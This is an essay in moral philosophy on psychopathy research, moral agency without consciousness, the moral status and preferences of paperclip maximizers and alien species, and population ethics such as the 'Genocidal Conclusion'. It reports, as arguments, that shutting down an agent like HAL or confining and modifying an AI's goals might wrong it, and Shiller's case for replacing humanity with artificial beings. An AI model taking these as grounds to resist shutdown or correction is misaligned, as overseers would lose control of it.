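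Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies asked about dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. Others measured moral reasoning, or which kinds of reasons people give most weight when they think about moral problems. None used the moral/conventional task. Across 27 samples, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the 0.10 was not statistically significant.

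Even these figures may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A willingness to sacrifice one person for several was also counted as unusual, but many utilitarians would make the same choice. About three quarters of the samples came from outside prisons and forensic hospitals, so most of the evidence is about ordinary people with varying levels of psychopathic traits, although there was no clear difference between types of sample.

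Marshall and colleagues also analyzed studies in which a total of 4,294 people reported which considerations matter to their moral judgments. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), but did not differ significantly on loyalty (−0.07). They seem to be a mild case of partial overlap, sharing other people's values but giving some of them less weight. However, the effect for harm was not significantly larger than the others, so psychopathy may just go with slightly less concern about most moral matters.

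Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The similar judgments are evidence that psychopaths know, but the claim that they don't care rests more on how they behave, because a test of judgment doesn't measure how much anyone cares.

Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes a newer experiment that comes closer to measuring this. He and his collaborators tested whether words like "murder" automatically prompted negative responses in prisoners in less than a second. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed this response, but it was much weaker or absent in those with high scores. The high scorers reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality, so they weren't simply unresponsive. Sinnott-Armstrong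 infers that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't *appreciate* that murder is wrong, which is what many insanity laws require.

The experiment is good evidence that psychopaths lack a quick emotional reaction, but appreciation may be more than such a reaction. A judge who has heard hundreds of murder cases might hardly react to the word "murder" and still understand very well why murder is wrong. Psychopaths may lack that understanding too, but the absence of a quick reaction doesn't show that they do.

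Psychopathy may affect both whether people know what is wrong and whether they care. *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study that asked some American online workers whether they found various actions acceptable and asked others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, it should be related to the first group's answers but not the second's. The results suggested that it also affects people's understanding of what society considers wrong.

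Together, the studies suggest that most psychopaths can identify moral wrongs fairly well but respond to them much more weakly than other people do. Psychopaths can therefore usually be blamed if blame requires only knowledge, but many may not be blameworthy if it requires appreciation or empathy. Sinnott-Armstrong would find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure facilities for treatment. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, Watson takes the middle position that people can blame a psychopath for the cruelty of his character without holding him morally accountable.

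### Agents without consciousness

Psychopaths have experiences, even if they lack some common emotions. An agent with no experiences at all might still have the four capacities, since it could notice that an act would cause pain, count this against the act and refrain. Semler's thesis argues that such an agent could be a moral agent. (It judges that the AI systems of early 2025 were not, because they lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence.)

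Carissa Véliz argues that moral agency requires sentience, because a being that has never felt anything can't understand what is bad about hurting someone. This is somewhat plausible, since most people learn what cruelty is partly by being hurt. But people can also understand harms they have never suffered. Someone who has never had a child can see why losing one is terrible, although perhaps only because they have felt other kinds of grief.

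On Shoemaker's theory, an agent without feelings might even be accountable. It could not feel what a victim feels, but it might have the other form of empathy, which is seeing facts about the victim's point of view as reasons. Rosen's account of resentment is harder to apply to such an agent, because if blaming someone includes thinking they deserve to suffer, it makes little sense to blame a being that can't suffer.

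In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) asks whether it should matter to us which kind of moral agent makes a decision. Semler imagines AI systems that reason well about morality and act from moral reasons but have no experiences. According to a principle Semler calls *Indifference*, there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. It doesn't matter which of two equally good human doctors makes a moral decision about a patient, so preferring a human to an equally good machine may look like mere prejudice in favor of our own species.

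Semler rejects Indifference because of two differences between human moral agents and the artificial ones in the example, not because humans make better decisions. Humans are also moral patients, while the artificial agents are not, though some philosophers would dispute that an agent must be conscious to be a moral patient. Humans also feel emotions, while the artificial agents have at most something that works like emotion. Semler argues that these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility, so it is sometimes wrong to let a non-conscious agent decide. For example, a family might want the doctor who decides to stop treating their mother to be someone who can feel the weight of that decision.

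This argument may also apply to some conscious agents. A psychopathic doctor has experiences and moral status, but might feel nothing when a patient dies. If the family has good reason not to want a machine to make the decision, they may have much the same reason not to want him to. A Babyeater doctor who loved its patients might be better in this one respect, even if it believed that eating children was right.

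## What such agents are owed and how much their goals count

People who meet a Babyeater have to decide how to treat it, whether or not anyone can blame it. If its ship were drifting toward a star, a human crew might well have a duty to rescue it. If it then asked the crew to help catch a runaway child, they would surely refuse. The crew could believe that the Babyeater matters for its own sake and still give no weight to one of its deepest wishes. Strange values might therefore affect how much an agent's goals count without affecting its moral status.

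### Whether values affect moral status

*Sentience* is the capacity for experience and feeling. *Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo 2022) recounts that many philosophers used to believe that only rational agents had moral status, and that many now believe sentience is enough. If sentience is enough, a sentient agent has moral status whatever its values are. For example, it is wrong to break a sadist's leg for fun, since it hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone else.

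A sentient paperclip maximizer is a harder case because paperclips are its only terminal value, so it can't object to pain in itself. If it minds pain apart from any effect on its output, it has a second terminal value and isn't strictly a paperclip maximizer. If it doesn't, its pain is more like a warning light. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a similar being, which experiences the color blue but feels no pleasure or pain and has no preferences about its experiences. He doubts that it would matter morally.

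Kagan thinks that agency can give a being moral status even if it has no feelings. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others*, a review of Kagan's 2019 book on animals, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) quote his broad definition of agency as "having various preferences and desires and acting on them". HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would qualify, and Kagan thinks that turning it off forever would wrong it. He also thinks that unfeeling robots from another planet would count morally if they showed deep concern for their offspring. In another review of the book, Sebo (2019) explains that Kagan calls any advanced agent a person, whether or not it is human. A paperclip maximizer could be a person in this sense, because the definition doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

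Kagan defines a desire roughly as a disposition to act in ways that, according to one's beliefs, will bring something about. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that this definition includes too much. Dennett has argued that even a thermostat has a simple belief about the temperature and a simple desire to change it. Moss might also qualify, since it grows away from the sun and toward the damp places where it thrives. Kagan replied that real beliefs and desires might require more complex representations than a thermostat or moss has. Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. But a distinction can hold without a sharp line, as the one between childhood and adulthood does.

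Their other, stronger objection is that caring about something, in the morally relevant sense, seems to involve feeling something. If the robots' anguish over their offspring is only behavior, a human moved by it has in a way been fooled. Brouwer and van der Deijl accept that a being without pleasure or pain would matter if it could feel longing. So they and Kagan mainly disagree about whether frustrating a desire can wrong someone who feels no frustration.

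In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith is unusually open to the idea that a being can be wronged even if it feels nothing. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) He imagines aliens who examine humans and decide that they aren't "schmonscious", because human introspection lacks some feature that the aliens' introspection has. Humans would not want the aliens to conclude that they could treat humans however they liked. This is a good reason to be cautious about beings whose consciousness is in doubt, but it doesn't show that anyone can wrong a being that certainly feels nothing.

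For Kant, moral status comes from rational nature, and Kantians disagree about what that includes. If it means the ability to set goals and reason about how to reach them, the paperclip maximizer may have it. If it means the ability to govern oneself by moral principles, the maximizer probably doesn't have it, and the Babyeaters may or may not. Either way, having the ability matters more for moral status than using it well. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that it is wrong to deny all respect even to a vicious man whose deeds make him unworthy of it.

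Kagan also argues, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, that the features that give beings moral status come in degrees, and that beings with more of them should count for more unless there is some special reason why not. People would then count for more than dogs. There could also be "superior beings" who count for more than people, which Kagan finds humbling but acceptable. A brilliant paperclip maximizer might be one of them.

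An agent's values could indirectly affect its status on this view. Kagan allows status to depend on a being's capacity for agency or on its capacity for welfare, and he thinks people have more welfare at stake than mice partly because they can have deeper relationships. A maximizer that can plan for a million years but can't love anyone would rank high on agency and low on welfare. An agent that lacks only the capacity for friendship might rank slightly below a human of equal intelligence. But ordinary people differ in their capacities too, and Kagan thinks these differences may be small enough to ignore. He suggests that in practice people should recognize perhaps four, five or six levels of status.

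None of these theories lowers a being's status because its values are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which killing beings with full moral status is equally wrong whatever their age, intelligence or temperament, other things being equal. Presumably this includes a cruel temperament. People may sometimes kill a cruel attacker in self-defense, but this is because of the attack.

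### A harmless but pointless goal

Suppose a harmless paperclip maximizer asked a human for a box of wire. Whether the wire would benefit the maximizer depends on what well-being is. If only pleasant experiences benefit anyone, the wire helps only if making paperclips feels good to the maximizer. If well-being consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, paperclips probably aren't among them, though achievement might be. If beings benefit from getting what they want, the wire helps the maximizer a great deal.

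In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) accepts the last of these ideas for the sake of argument and assumes that anything that can receive such benefits has a welfare. Mogensen argues that, given these assumptions, there are good reasons to think that some beings that cannot be conscious have a welfare. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare*, Veit thinks that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini are too quick to reject the view that only pleasure and pain matter, but grants for the sake of discussion that the other two theories seem to apply to systems without consciousness.

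Philosophers who think that people benefit from getting what they want usually don't count every urge. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about turning them on. Turning on one more radio doesn't seem to improve his life. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many desire theorists try to exclude such compulsions by counting only *genuine* desires. If a genuine desire must have some connection to conscious experience, an unfeeling maximizer has no welfare on this theory. But if a desire is genuine whenever it fits with everything else the agent thinks and wants, the maximizer's desire is among the most genuine.

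John Rawls gives a more sympathetic example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls concludes that if it is the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and nobody can change that, then counting grass is good for him. This conclusion may not extend to a paperclip maximizer, because it may not enjoy anything.

It may also want things that have no bearing on its own welfare. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, wanting the stranger to recover, and then forgetting about it. If the stranger does recover, Parfit's wish has come true, but his own life doesn't seem to have gone any better. Some philosophers therefore count only desires about one's own life, so a perfectly selfless agent might get everything it wanted without being better off. A paperclip maximizer has no desires about its own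 life except as means to paperclips. It would let another machine do the work, or melt itself down for the metal, if that produced more paperclips.

Others may not have much reason to help an agent even when the help would really benefit it. T. M. Scanlon pointed out in 1975 that a man's willingness to go hungry to build a monument to his god doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as his claim to help in getting enough to eat. A paperclip maximizer might likewise have a claim to keep its own wire, but little or no claim to a share of a hospital's budget.

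On the other hand, a goal can give others a reason to help even if achieving it benefits nobody. Many people think they should carry out the wishes of the dead, for example. Carlsmith argues that part of being nice is giving other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Kant similarly thought people have a duty to promote one another's goals, unless those goals are immoral. On either view, the passing human may have some reason to hand over the wire if doing so is almost no trouble.

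### Eating children and enjoying cruelty

The Babyeaters' goal harms others. Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, would weigh the adults' wish to eat their children against the children's wish to live. The children far outnumber the adults, so for the custom to be justified, each adult's wish to keep it would have to outweigh the wishes of about 99 eaten children.

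But adding up preferences could also favor the adults. Suppose a parent hides a single child, and a billion other Babyeaters each slightly prefer that someone eat it. Their combined preferences might outweigh the child's. Many people would think it wrong even to make this comparison.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi first replaces people's actual preferences with those they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. A coherent Caligula would still want to be cruel after this correction, but Harsanyi then excludes all clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thinks that utilitarianism rests on goodwill among the members of a moral community. In his view, someone who wants to hurt others is still a member, but the hostile part of his personality has no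 claim to be counted.

Many people who aren't utilitarians would also discount sadistic pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pleasure is often a legitimate reason to act, but the pleasure someone would get from killing a being with full moral status doesn't count as a reason at all.

One objection to Harsanyi is that a sadist's pleasure may be bad only because he usually gets it by making others suffer. J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that others are in agony and is delighted. Smart thought this better than a universe in which the same being is miserable about the imaginary suffering, since nobody is in agony in either. If Smart is right, it might be kind to give Caligula actors who only pretend to suffer. Harsanyi's rule gives no reason to do this, though goodwill toward Caligula might.

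Excluding preferences because of their motives also has odd results. A slave's resentment of his master seems quite different from malice. The Babyeaters act out of duty, so a rule against malice might exclude Caligula's harmless evening at the theater but not the Babyeaters' deadly custom.

Harsanyi later proposed excluding all preferences about how other people fare, including kind ones. This would exclude the preferences of the billion onlookers who want someone to eat the hidden child. But the proposal might still include each parent's wish to do what it sees as its duty, because that wish is partly about the parent's own life.

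Excluding cruel preferences raises a further difficulty for agents that have fewer values than humans do. Harsanyi can exclude Caligula's cruelty and still consider his hunger and headaches. But if an alien's only terminal value were the suffering of others, Harsanyi would admit it to the moral community and yet count none of its preferences. Even its wish to live would depend on an excluded preference, because it would want to survive only to cause more suffering.

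R. M. Hare chose to count every preference, however nasty, and to rely on the facts to avoid terrible conclusions. He argued that the Romans could have replaced their bloody games with chariot races, which would have been just as exciting. This is a good answer for humans, who can enjoy many things, but it doesn't help with an alien that wants only suffering.

A better rule might be to judge a preference by what satisfying it would require, whatever the motive behind it. A preference would then give nobody a reason to wrong a third party, but it might still give others a reason to look for a harmless substitute. The crew would have no reason to return the runaway child, though they might have some reason to help the Babyeaters find another way to honor their tribe.

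### Comparing a human's good with a maximizer's

Anyone who gives a paperclip maximizer's goals some weight needs some idea of how much. Economists can measure the strength of one agent's preferences by offering it gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between her present life and a gamble with a 90% chance of an ideal life and a 10% chance of death. On a scale where death is 0 and the ideal life is 1, her present life scores 0.9. Similarly, if a maximizer is indifferent between 900 paperclips and a 90% chance of 1,000 (and otherwise none), then 900 paperclips score 0.9 on a scale where none is 0 and 1,000 is 1.

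The matching scores don't mean that the last 100 paperclips matter as much to the maximizer as the difference between her present life and an ideal one does to her. The zero and the unit on each scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the maximizer's scores by a million would describe its choices equally well, so the gambles alone aren't enough to compare its gains with hers.

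One way to get a common scale is to score every agent's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. This rule strangely favors agents with modest goals. If the universe could hold 10³⁰ paperclips, a billion more would raise a paperclip maximizer's score by 10⁻²¹. But an agent that wants a thousand paperclips, and doesn't care about anything beyond that, would go from 0 to 1 when it got them. By this rule, giving it those paperclips would be as good as taking a human from the worst possible life to the best.

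Harsanyi proposed a different method for comparing two people, in which someone imagines being in each one's position with that person's tastes and asks which would be worse. He admitted that this assumes people react in basically similar ways once one allows for differences in taste and upbringing. That assumption is reasonable when a music lover tries to understand a football fan. But if a paperclip maximizer feels nothing when it gets a paperclip, there is no experience to imagine, and a human who tries will probably imagine how a human who loved paperclips would feel.

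The maximizer's behavior is also weak evidence of how strongly it wants paperclips. It would sacrifice everything, including its own existence, for one extra paperclip. This would be a sign of overwhelming desire in a human, but in the maximizer it shows only that no other goal competes with paperclips. Similarly, a thermostat does nothing except keep a room at 20 degrees, and that isn't evidence of a strong desire to do so.

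Kagan's hierarchy doesn't solve this problem. It might imply that a given amount of welfare counts for more in one being than in another, but applying it requires a way to tell whether the two amounts are equal.

### Neighbors who like paperclips

Carlsmith's approach requires fewer of these comparisons. It starts with a liberal society much like ours, except that one group of people love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and careful to obey the law, but they mainly want to spend their own money making paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their garages and living rooms. By ordinary liberal standards, nobody has the right to stop them, just as nobody has the right to stop their neighbors from collecting stamps, listening to noise music or watching trashy television while drunk.

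Carlsmith uses the term *meddling preference* for a preference about what others do with what is properly theirs. Utilitarians may have many such preferences, because almost any hobby produces less happiness than the best use of the same time and materials. In theory, a utilitarian with enough power might replace existing people with something that turned their atoms into pleasure more efficiently. Carlsmith points out that this makes utilitarianism look much like paperclip maximizing, since both treat everyone's resources as raw material for something better.

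This tolerance has limits. People may not torture children, even in their own homes, and abuses inside a country can justify crossing its borders. In these cases, outsiders cross one boundary to stop a violation of another. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to a person who wakes up in an alien civilization and is strong enough to take it over. If the aliens have something like factory farms, the suffering there may justify interfering. If they are peaceful, feel no suffering and little happiness, and spend everything on paperclips, the newcomer should probably leave them mostly alone, however much he would prefer them to have more fun.

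Being nice to agents with different values means treating them with respect, not killing or enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice. It does not require adopting their goals. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, partly because it would give weight to the preferences of paperclip maximizers and sadists.

The approach depends on deciding what belongs to whom, which Carlsmith admits is difficult. For example, could a government tax rich paperclip lovers to help a much larger number of poor agents who want staples? That is hard to answer without comparing what each side would gain or lose. Where the boundaries lie also depends on moral status. A Babyeater might claim that its children are its own business, just as a collector's stamps are the collector's. Humans can reply that the children have their own interests, and therefore their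 own boundaries.

### Two interventions in *Three Worlds Collide*

In *Three Worlds Collide*, humans consider changing another species, the Babyeaters, and then learn that a third species wants to change humans. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky chose to have the Babyeaters eat conscious, suffering children rather than merely waste resources on paperclips. The human crew are willing to use force to save the children, but they look for ways to preserve Babyeater culture. This fits Carlsmith's distinction well, because the crew want to stop a harm, not to make the Babyeaters' way of life more like their own.

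The Super Happy People, who are far more powerful than the other two species, reason about humans in much the same way. They are horrified that humans let their children suffer when humans could alter themselves to prevent it. They propose a compromise in which all three species would change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious. Humans would no longer suffer, and both humans and Super Happy People would start eating unconscious infants of their own, so that the compromise also reflected some of the Babyeaters' values.

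The Super Happy People think they too are protecting children from harm, so they don't see this as meddling. Humans can't answer them just by saying that families should be left alone, since the Babyeaters could say the same. If a human child is in agony and a visitor has a safe painkiller, the parents have no good reason to refuse it, so the Super Happy People may be right on this point.

Their proposal goes much further than painkillers. Saving the Babyeaters' children would restrain the adults but leave their minds unchanged, while the compromise would change what adult humans feel and value. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss a similar issue by imagining Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose developers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe. They argue that if a being like Emma merits moral consideration, treating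 it this way could easily be deeply wrong, even though nobody should create dangerous systems and leave them uncontrolled.

The Super Happy People might answer that they are acting for humans' own good, and full moral status doesn't rule out all paternalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, adults may overrule a seven-year-old in some matters for her own sake, although most people think her status is equal to theirs. But adult humans can understand the proposal and what they would lose, and most would presumably refuse it, so the gap in intelligence between the species doesn't justify treating them like children.

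If altering unwilling adults wrongs them, however, it also wrongs the Babyeaters. The case for altering the Babyeaters is stronger than the case for altering the humans, because a great many children die with each year of delay. But if force or persuasion could save the children, altering the adults would need further justification. The humans can't object to being altered themselves and approve of altering the Babyeaters merely because they prefer the result.

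Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Super Happy People transform humanity. In the other, the crew destroy an inhabited star system to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity, killing everyone who can't leave in time. The crew's choice is hard to defend by appealing to boundaries, because they prevent an unwanted change to human minds by killing people who never agreed to die.

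### How people judge harmful beings

Most of the theories above separate a being's moral status from its character, but people often don't. The psychology review *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015) identifies three main factors that lead people to think a being deserves moral concern: its capacity to suffer, its intelligence or autonomy, and its disposition.

Some of the evidence about disposition comes from four studies in *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014), which Faunalytics, an organization that summarizes research on animals, describes as online surveys of Americans. Participants judged photographs of real animals in the first study, an invented alien species in the second, and a stray dog in the last two. They thought harmful creatures deserved less moral concern, regardless of how intelligent the creatures seemed or how much they could suffer. The third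 study found that a harmful disposition mattered, rather than the ability to act on it. The fourth found that participants were mainly concerned about harm to humans. A Babyeater that threatened only its own young might therefore lose less sympathy than a dog that bites people.

*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) extended this work to people and companies. The American participants read a short description and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how much the target deserved protection from harm. The table gives the average scores in three of the paper's six studies.

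| Target | Participants | Most harmful version | Middle version | Least harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, a mugger, a shop worker or a charity volunteer | 60 | 4.02 | 5.89 | 6.12 |
| David, who harms others, does neither or helps them | 90 | 4.46 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| A company whose cigarettes are more or less deadly | 98 | 4.07 | 4.96 | 4.81 |

Doing harm lowered the scores, but doing good hardly raised them. The participants also thought harmful people had less of a mind. They gave John the mugger 3.35 out of 7 for abilities such as planning, compared with 5.06 for John the shop worker and 5.95 for John the volunteer. This contradicts an earlier theory that people see wrongdoers as especially capable agents.

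Perhaps the participants simply disliked the harmful characters. In another study, with 96 people, a taxi driver named John was described as torturing stray animals, playing the guitar or delivering meals to the needy. Once Khamitov and colleagues adjusted for how much people liked him, harmfulness no longer had a significant effect on his moral standing. But ratings of his harmfulness and of how much people liked him were so closely related (a correlation of −0.90) that statistically separating their effects tells us little.

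The study of David was a better test, because the helpful David was meant to be unpleasant and the other two likeable. People liked the helpful David less than the David who neither helped nor harmed anyone (3.76 compared with 5.32), but thought both deserved about the same moral concern. So dislike alone probably doesn't explain the results. But the samples were small, and Piazza worked on both sets of studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

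The lower scores are also hard to interpret. Someone who says a mugger deserves less protection from harm may be thinking of prison, and may still believe his toothache matters as much as anyone's. The mugger's average score was still at the middle of the scale, so participants had not stopped caring about him altogether. Their low opinion of his mind may be a bigger problem when people judge aliens. People who learned what Babyeaters do might underestimate how well Babyeaters can think, although in the story they are scientists who built a starship.

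## Whether such agents are worth creating or trusting with the future

Any duties people have toward a Babyeater or a paperclip maximizer begin once it exists. Those duties don't settle whether anyone should create one, or let it decide what happens to the rest of the universe. A couple who can't look after a child may have good reason not to have one, but they would still owe the child a great deal if they did.

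### The Genocidal Conclusion

Ghatanathoah's 2013 LessWrong post, which prompted the question about 20 moral components, was mainly about which beings to create. It begins with the economist Robin Hanson's axiom that "morality should exist". Hanson means that there should be creatures who know what is moral and act on it. If a theory implies that such creatures should exterminate themselves in ordinary circumstances, he thinks that is reason enough to reject it.

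Ghatanathoah argues that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, has this implication. The argument adapts a well-known puzzle about population size. With some invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. A thousand humans have 100 units of welfare each, for a total of 100,000.
2. Someone adds a thousand paperclip maximizers whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, and in the process raises every human to 101. The total is now 102,000, and nobody has lost anything.
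3. Everyone then shares the welfare equally, in a way that also increases it slightly, so that each being has 52 units. The total is 104,000.
4. After many more rounds of adding and sharing, a thousand humans and 999,000 maximizers have 1 unit each, for a total of a million.

A total utilitarian must consider the last population ten times as good as the first. Each maximizer wants a slightly different kind of paperclip, so one's success doesn't benefit the others. If all the added beings were human, this would be what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. In Ghatanathoah's version, the added beings also care nothing for love, curiosity or morality. If an asteroid were coming and people could save only the humans or only the maximizers, total utilitarianism would require saving the maximizers.

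Ghatanathoah repeats the argument with mice that feel slightly more pleasure than pain, and again with human sociopaths. The *Genocidal Conclusion* is that moral beings ought to die out, or nearly so, to make room for creatures that are easier to satisfy. The easiest creature to satisfy might be one that only wants to live for one second and then die. On a small scale, the conclusion implies that killing a person with a good life ahead is fine if a slightly happier person takes their place.

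Shiller accepts a conclusion of this kind (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires a fairly small sacrifice. If people could design artificial creatures with better lives than humans have, he thinks they should engineer humanity's extinction and leave the planet's resources to those creatures. If people went extinct by no longer having children, this would avoid the killing that makes the Genocidal Conclusion so repellent, but it would still conflict with Hanson's axiom if the new creatures had no morality.

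A critic in the comments objected that total utilitarians would favor mice only if a given amount of food and space produced more welfare in mice than in people. The critic later guessed that one human is worth about a million mice, and doubted that a human needs a million times the resources of a mouse. That seems right, since feeding a person costs perhaps hundreds of times as much as feeding a mouse. But the reply is weaker against designed beings, because a designer could keep reducing the resources needed to satisfy their desires. It also leaves total utilitarians committed to replacing humanity if other beings ever did produce more welfare from the same resources.

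### Bad to create but owed a good life

Ghatanathoah's remedy, *ideal consequentialism*, holds that the sum of welfare is not the only thing that matters when creating new beings. People should aim to create creatures that value many of the things humans value, such as knowledge, friendship, beauty and cooperation. The creatures need not value all of these, or in the same proportions, "for diversity is an important ideal as well". Agents that share only some human values are therefore welcome if they share enough of them, and an alien with humane values would be more worth creating than a human sociopath.

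Forcing these ideals on anyone would be pointless. A paperclip maximizer forced to pretend to make friends would not add any friendship to the world, because friendship requires someone who cares about it.

Ghatanathoah, however, distinguishes whether an agent is worth creating from whether it is worth caring about once it exists. If people created a paperclip maximizer by mistake, Ghatanathoah thinks they might have a duty to make sure it lived a good life, even though creating it was bad. On this view, existing humans and animals matter equally, and humane values take priority only in choosing whom to create. Beings with alien values would also have a claim on resources that could otherwise support creatures with humane ones, which is another reason not to create them.

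One commenter compared these priorities to those of a nobleman who helps peasants only when the nobles lose nothing by it. Ghatanathoah answered that deciding not to create someone can't insult that person, because there is nobody to insult. This answer is good but limited. Not creating AI systems that merit moral consideration would also avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of AI, which Bradley and Saad treat as separate dangers. They think it would be extremely hard to avoid both once such systems exist.

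The distinction is harder to apply to beings that reproduce. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people accidentally create minds that want to build giant cheesecakes. Ghatanathoah suggests that humans may have to let them build some cheesecakes, but should limit their reproduction to save resources for creatures with humane values. The cheesecake makers might not mind if they want offspring only as extra bakers. But limiting the births of a species that loved its young would harm parents who already exist, and they would object strongly, as humans would if the Super Happy People limited human births.

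### Partly moral beings and the surviving apes

The commenter Ghatanathoah also thought a partly moral being might be partly worth creating, and supports this by comparing three futures: humanity and other life survive, humanity dies out but the other great apes survive, or all life on Earth ends. Ghatanathoah expects most people to prefer them in that order, because the other great apes probably share at least some human moral values.

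Most people may well prefer the survival of apes to a dead planet, but shared values are only one possible reason. Apes can enjoy their lives, so someone who cares only about pleasure would have the same preference. Others might hope that apes would eventually evolve into something more like humans.

Another of Ghatanathoah's examples is a better test. Everyone on Earth dies in a disaster, and much later another intelligent species evolves. Ghatanathoah would prefer a species with humanlike values to one with very different values, even if the second had more total welfare, as long as the first also had good lives. Total welfare can't explain this preference, since the second species would have more of it. Many people might share the preference, though a utilitarian would regard it as a bias toward the familiar.

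Partial worth is also difficult to combine with another of Ghatanathoah's claims. To block the Genocidal Conclusion, Ghatanathoah says that no number of paperclip-loving creatures could be as valuable as the human race. But there could be a series of 21 kinds of being, the first with all 20 human moral components and each later kind with one fewer, down to none. If a large enough number of each kind is always at least as good as any given number of the kind before it, then a large enough number of beings with no components would be at least as good as humanity.

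So if Ghatanathoah is right about the paperclip lovers, there must be a point in the line where no number of extra beings can make up for losing one more component. Some components might be that important. In a later discussion, Ghatanathoah mentions Yudkowsky's suggestion that any intelligent creature should have consciousness, sympathy and a capacity for boredom. Of these, boredom is again the least convincing.

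### Fifty humans, a hundred happy animals

A follow-up post, *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, tests the remedy with numbers for total welfare. Ghatanathoah finds four judgments attractive, but together they form a cycle.

| What people could create | Total welfare | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with 50 | 50 | Better than happy animals with 100 |
| Happy animals with 100 | 100 | Good, but not as good as the humans |
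| Humans with 50 and suffering animals with −75 | −25 | Worse than creating nobody |
| Happy animals with 100 and suffering animals with −75 | 25 | Better than creating nobody |

Suppose people plan to create the population in the last row. According to the first row, it would be better to replace the happy animals with humans. But that gives the population in the third row, which is worse than creating nobody, and creating nobody is worse than the original plan. Someone who followed all these judgments could cycle through the three options forever, counting each change as an improvement.

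Ghatanathoah breaks the circle with a rule that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with a positive total. Strangely, this implies that if existing humans had 50 units of welfare and suffering animals had −75, and the humans couldn't help those animals, the humans might have a duty to create happy animals with more than 25 units. This would make the total positive but do nothing for the suffering animals.

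The follow-up considers four other solutions:

- Count human values more heavily in the sum. Ghatanathoah dislikes this because it would permit large harms to animals for small human gains.
- Ignore populations that can't affect one another.
- Say that the last population in the table is good only because it prevents extinction.
- Let some reasons override others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Humane values would override the reasons to create happy animals, but not the reasons to avoid creating suffering ones. Ghatanathoah suspects that this would produce new contradictions.

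In an update, Ghatanathoah attributes the problem to confusing two choices. Someone choosing whom to create should prefer a person who will have 100 units of welfare to one who will have 95. But once the person with 95 exists, it would be wrong to kill them and create the other. Similarly, one could decline to create happy humans but refuse to harm existing ones in order to create happy animals.

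That distinction is sound, and it is a good objection to the view that people are replaceable. But only the rule about negative totals breaks the circle. The distinction doesn't break it, because nobody has created any of the populations in the table yet.

The critic then pointed out that the rule violates *separability*, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on beings it doesn't affect. Suppose someone could create one happy human, together with animals whose suffering comes to −50, in an otherwise empty universe. The rule forbids this because the total would be negative. But if happy animals with 100 units of welfare live in a distant supercluster, the total is positive and the rule no longer forbids the same choice. The theory even seems to recommend it, since humans take priority over happy animals. People on Earth would therefore need to know the welfare of animals in other galaxies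 to judge whether such a choice was right.

Ghatanathoah replied that it would be wrong to inflict huge harm on animals to create a moderately happy human, because harming is different from not creating. This works if the −50 is harm to existing animals, but not if the suffering animals are created along with the human, since the choice then harms no existing animal. Ghatanathoah could say that creating miserable animals is wrong whatever else exists, but then creating the last population in the table should be wrong too. Ignoring populations that can't affect each other would solve the problem for distant galaxies, but not for happy mice in the next valley that the choice wouldn't affect.

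The replies therefore fail to restore separability, though a theory like this may not need full separability. If diversity is valuable, the worth of creating a new kind of creature depends partly on which kinds already exist. For this reason, another commenter in the same discussion would give each additional human less value, so that creating something else would eventually be better. But even if distant beings make a new species less of a novelty, it doesn't follow that they make it acceptable to create animals in agony.

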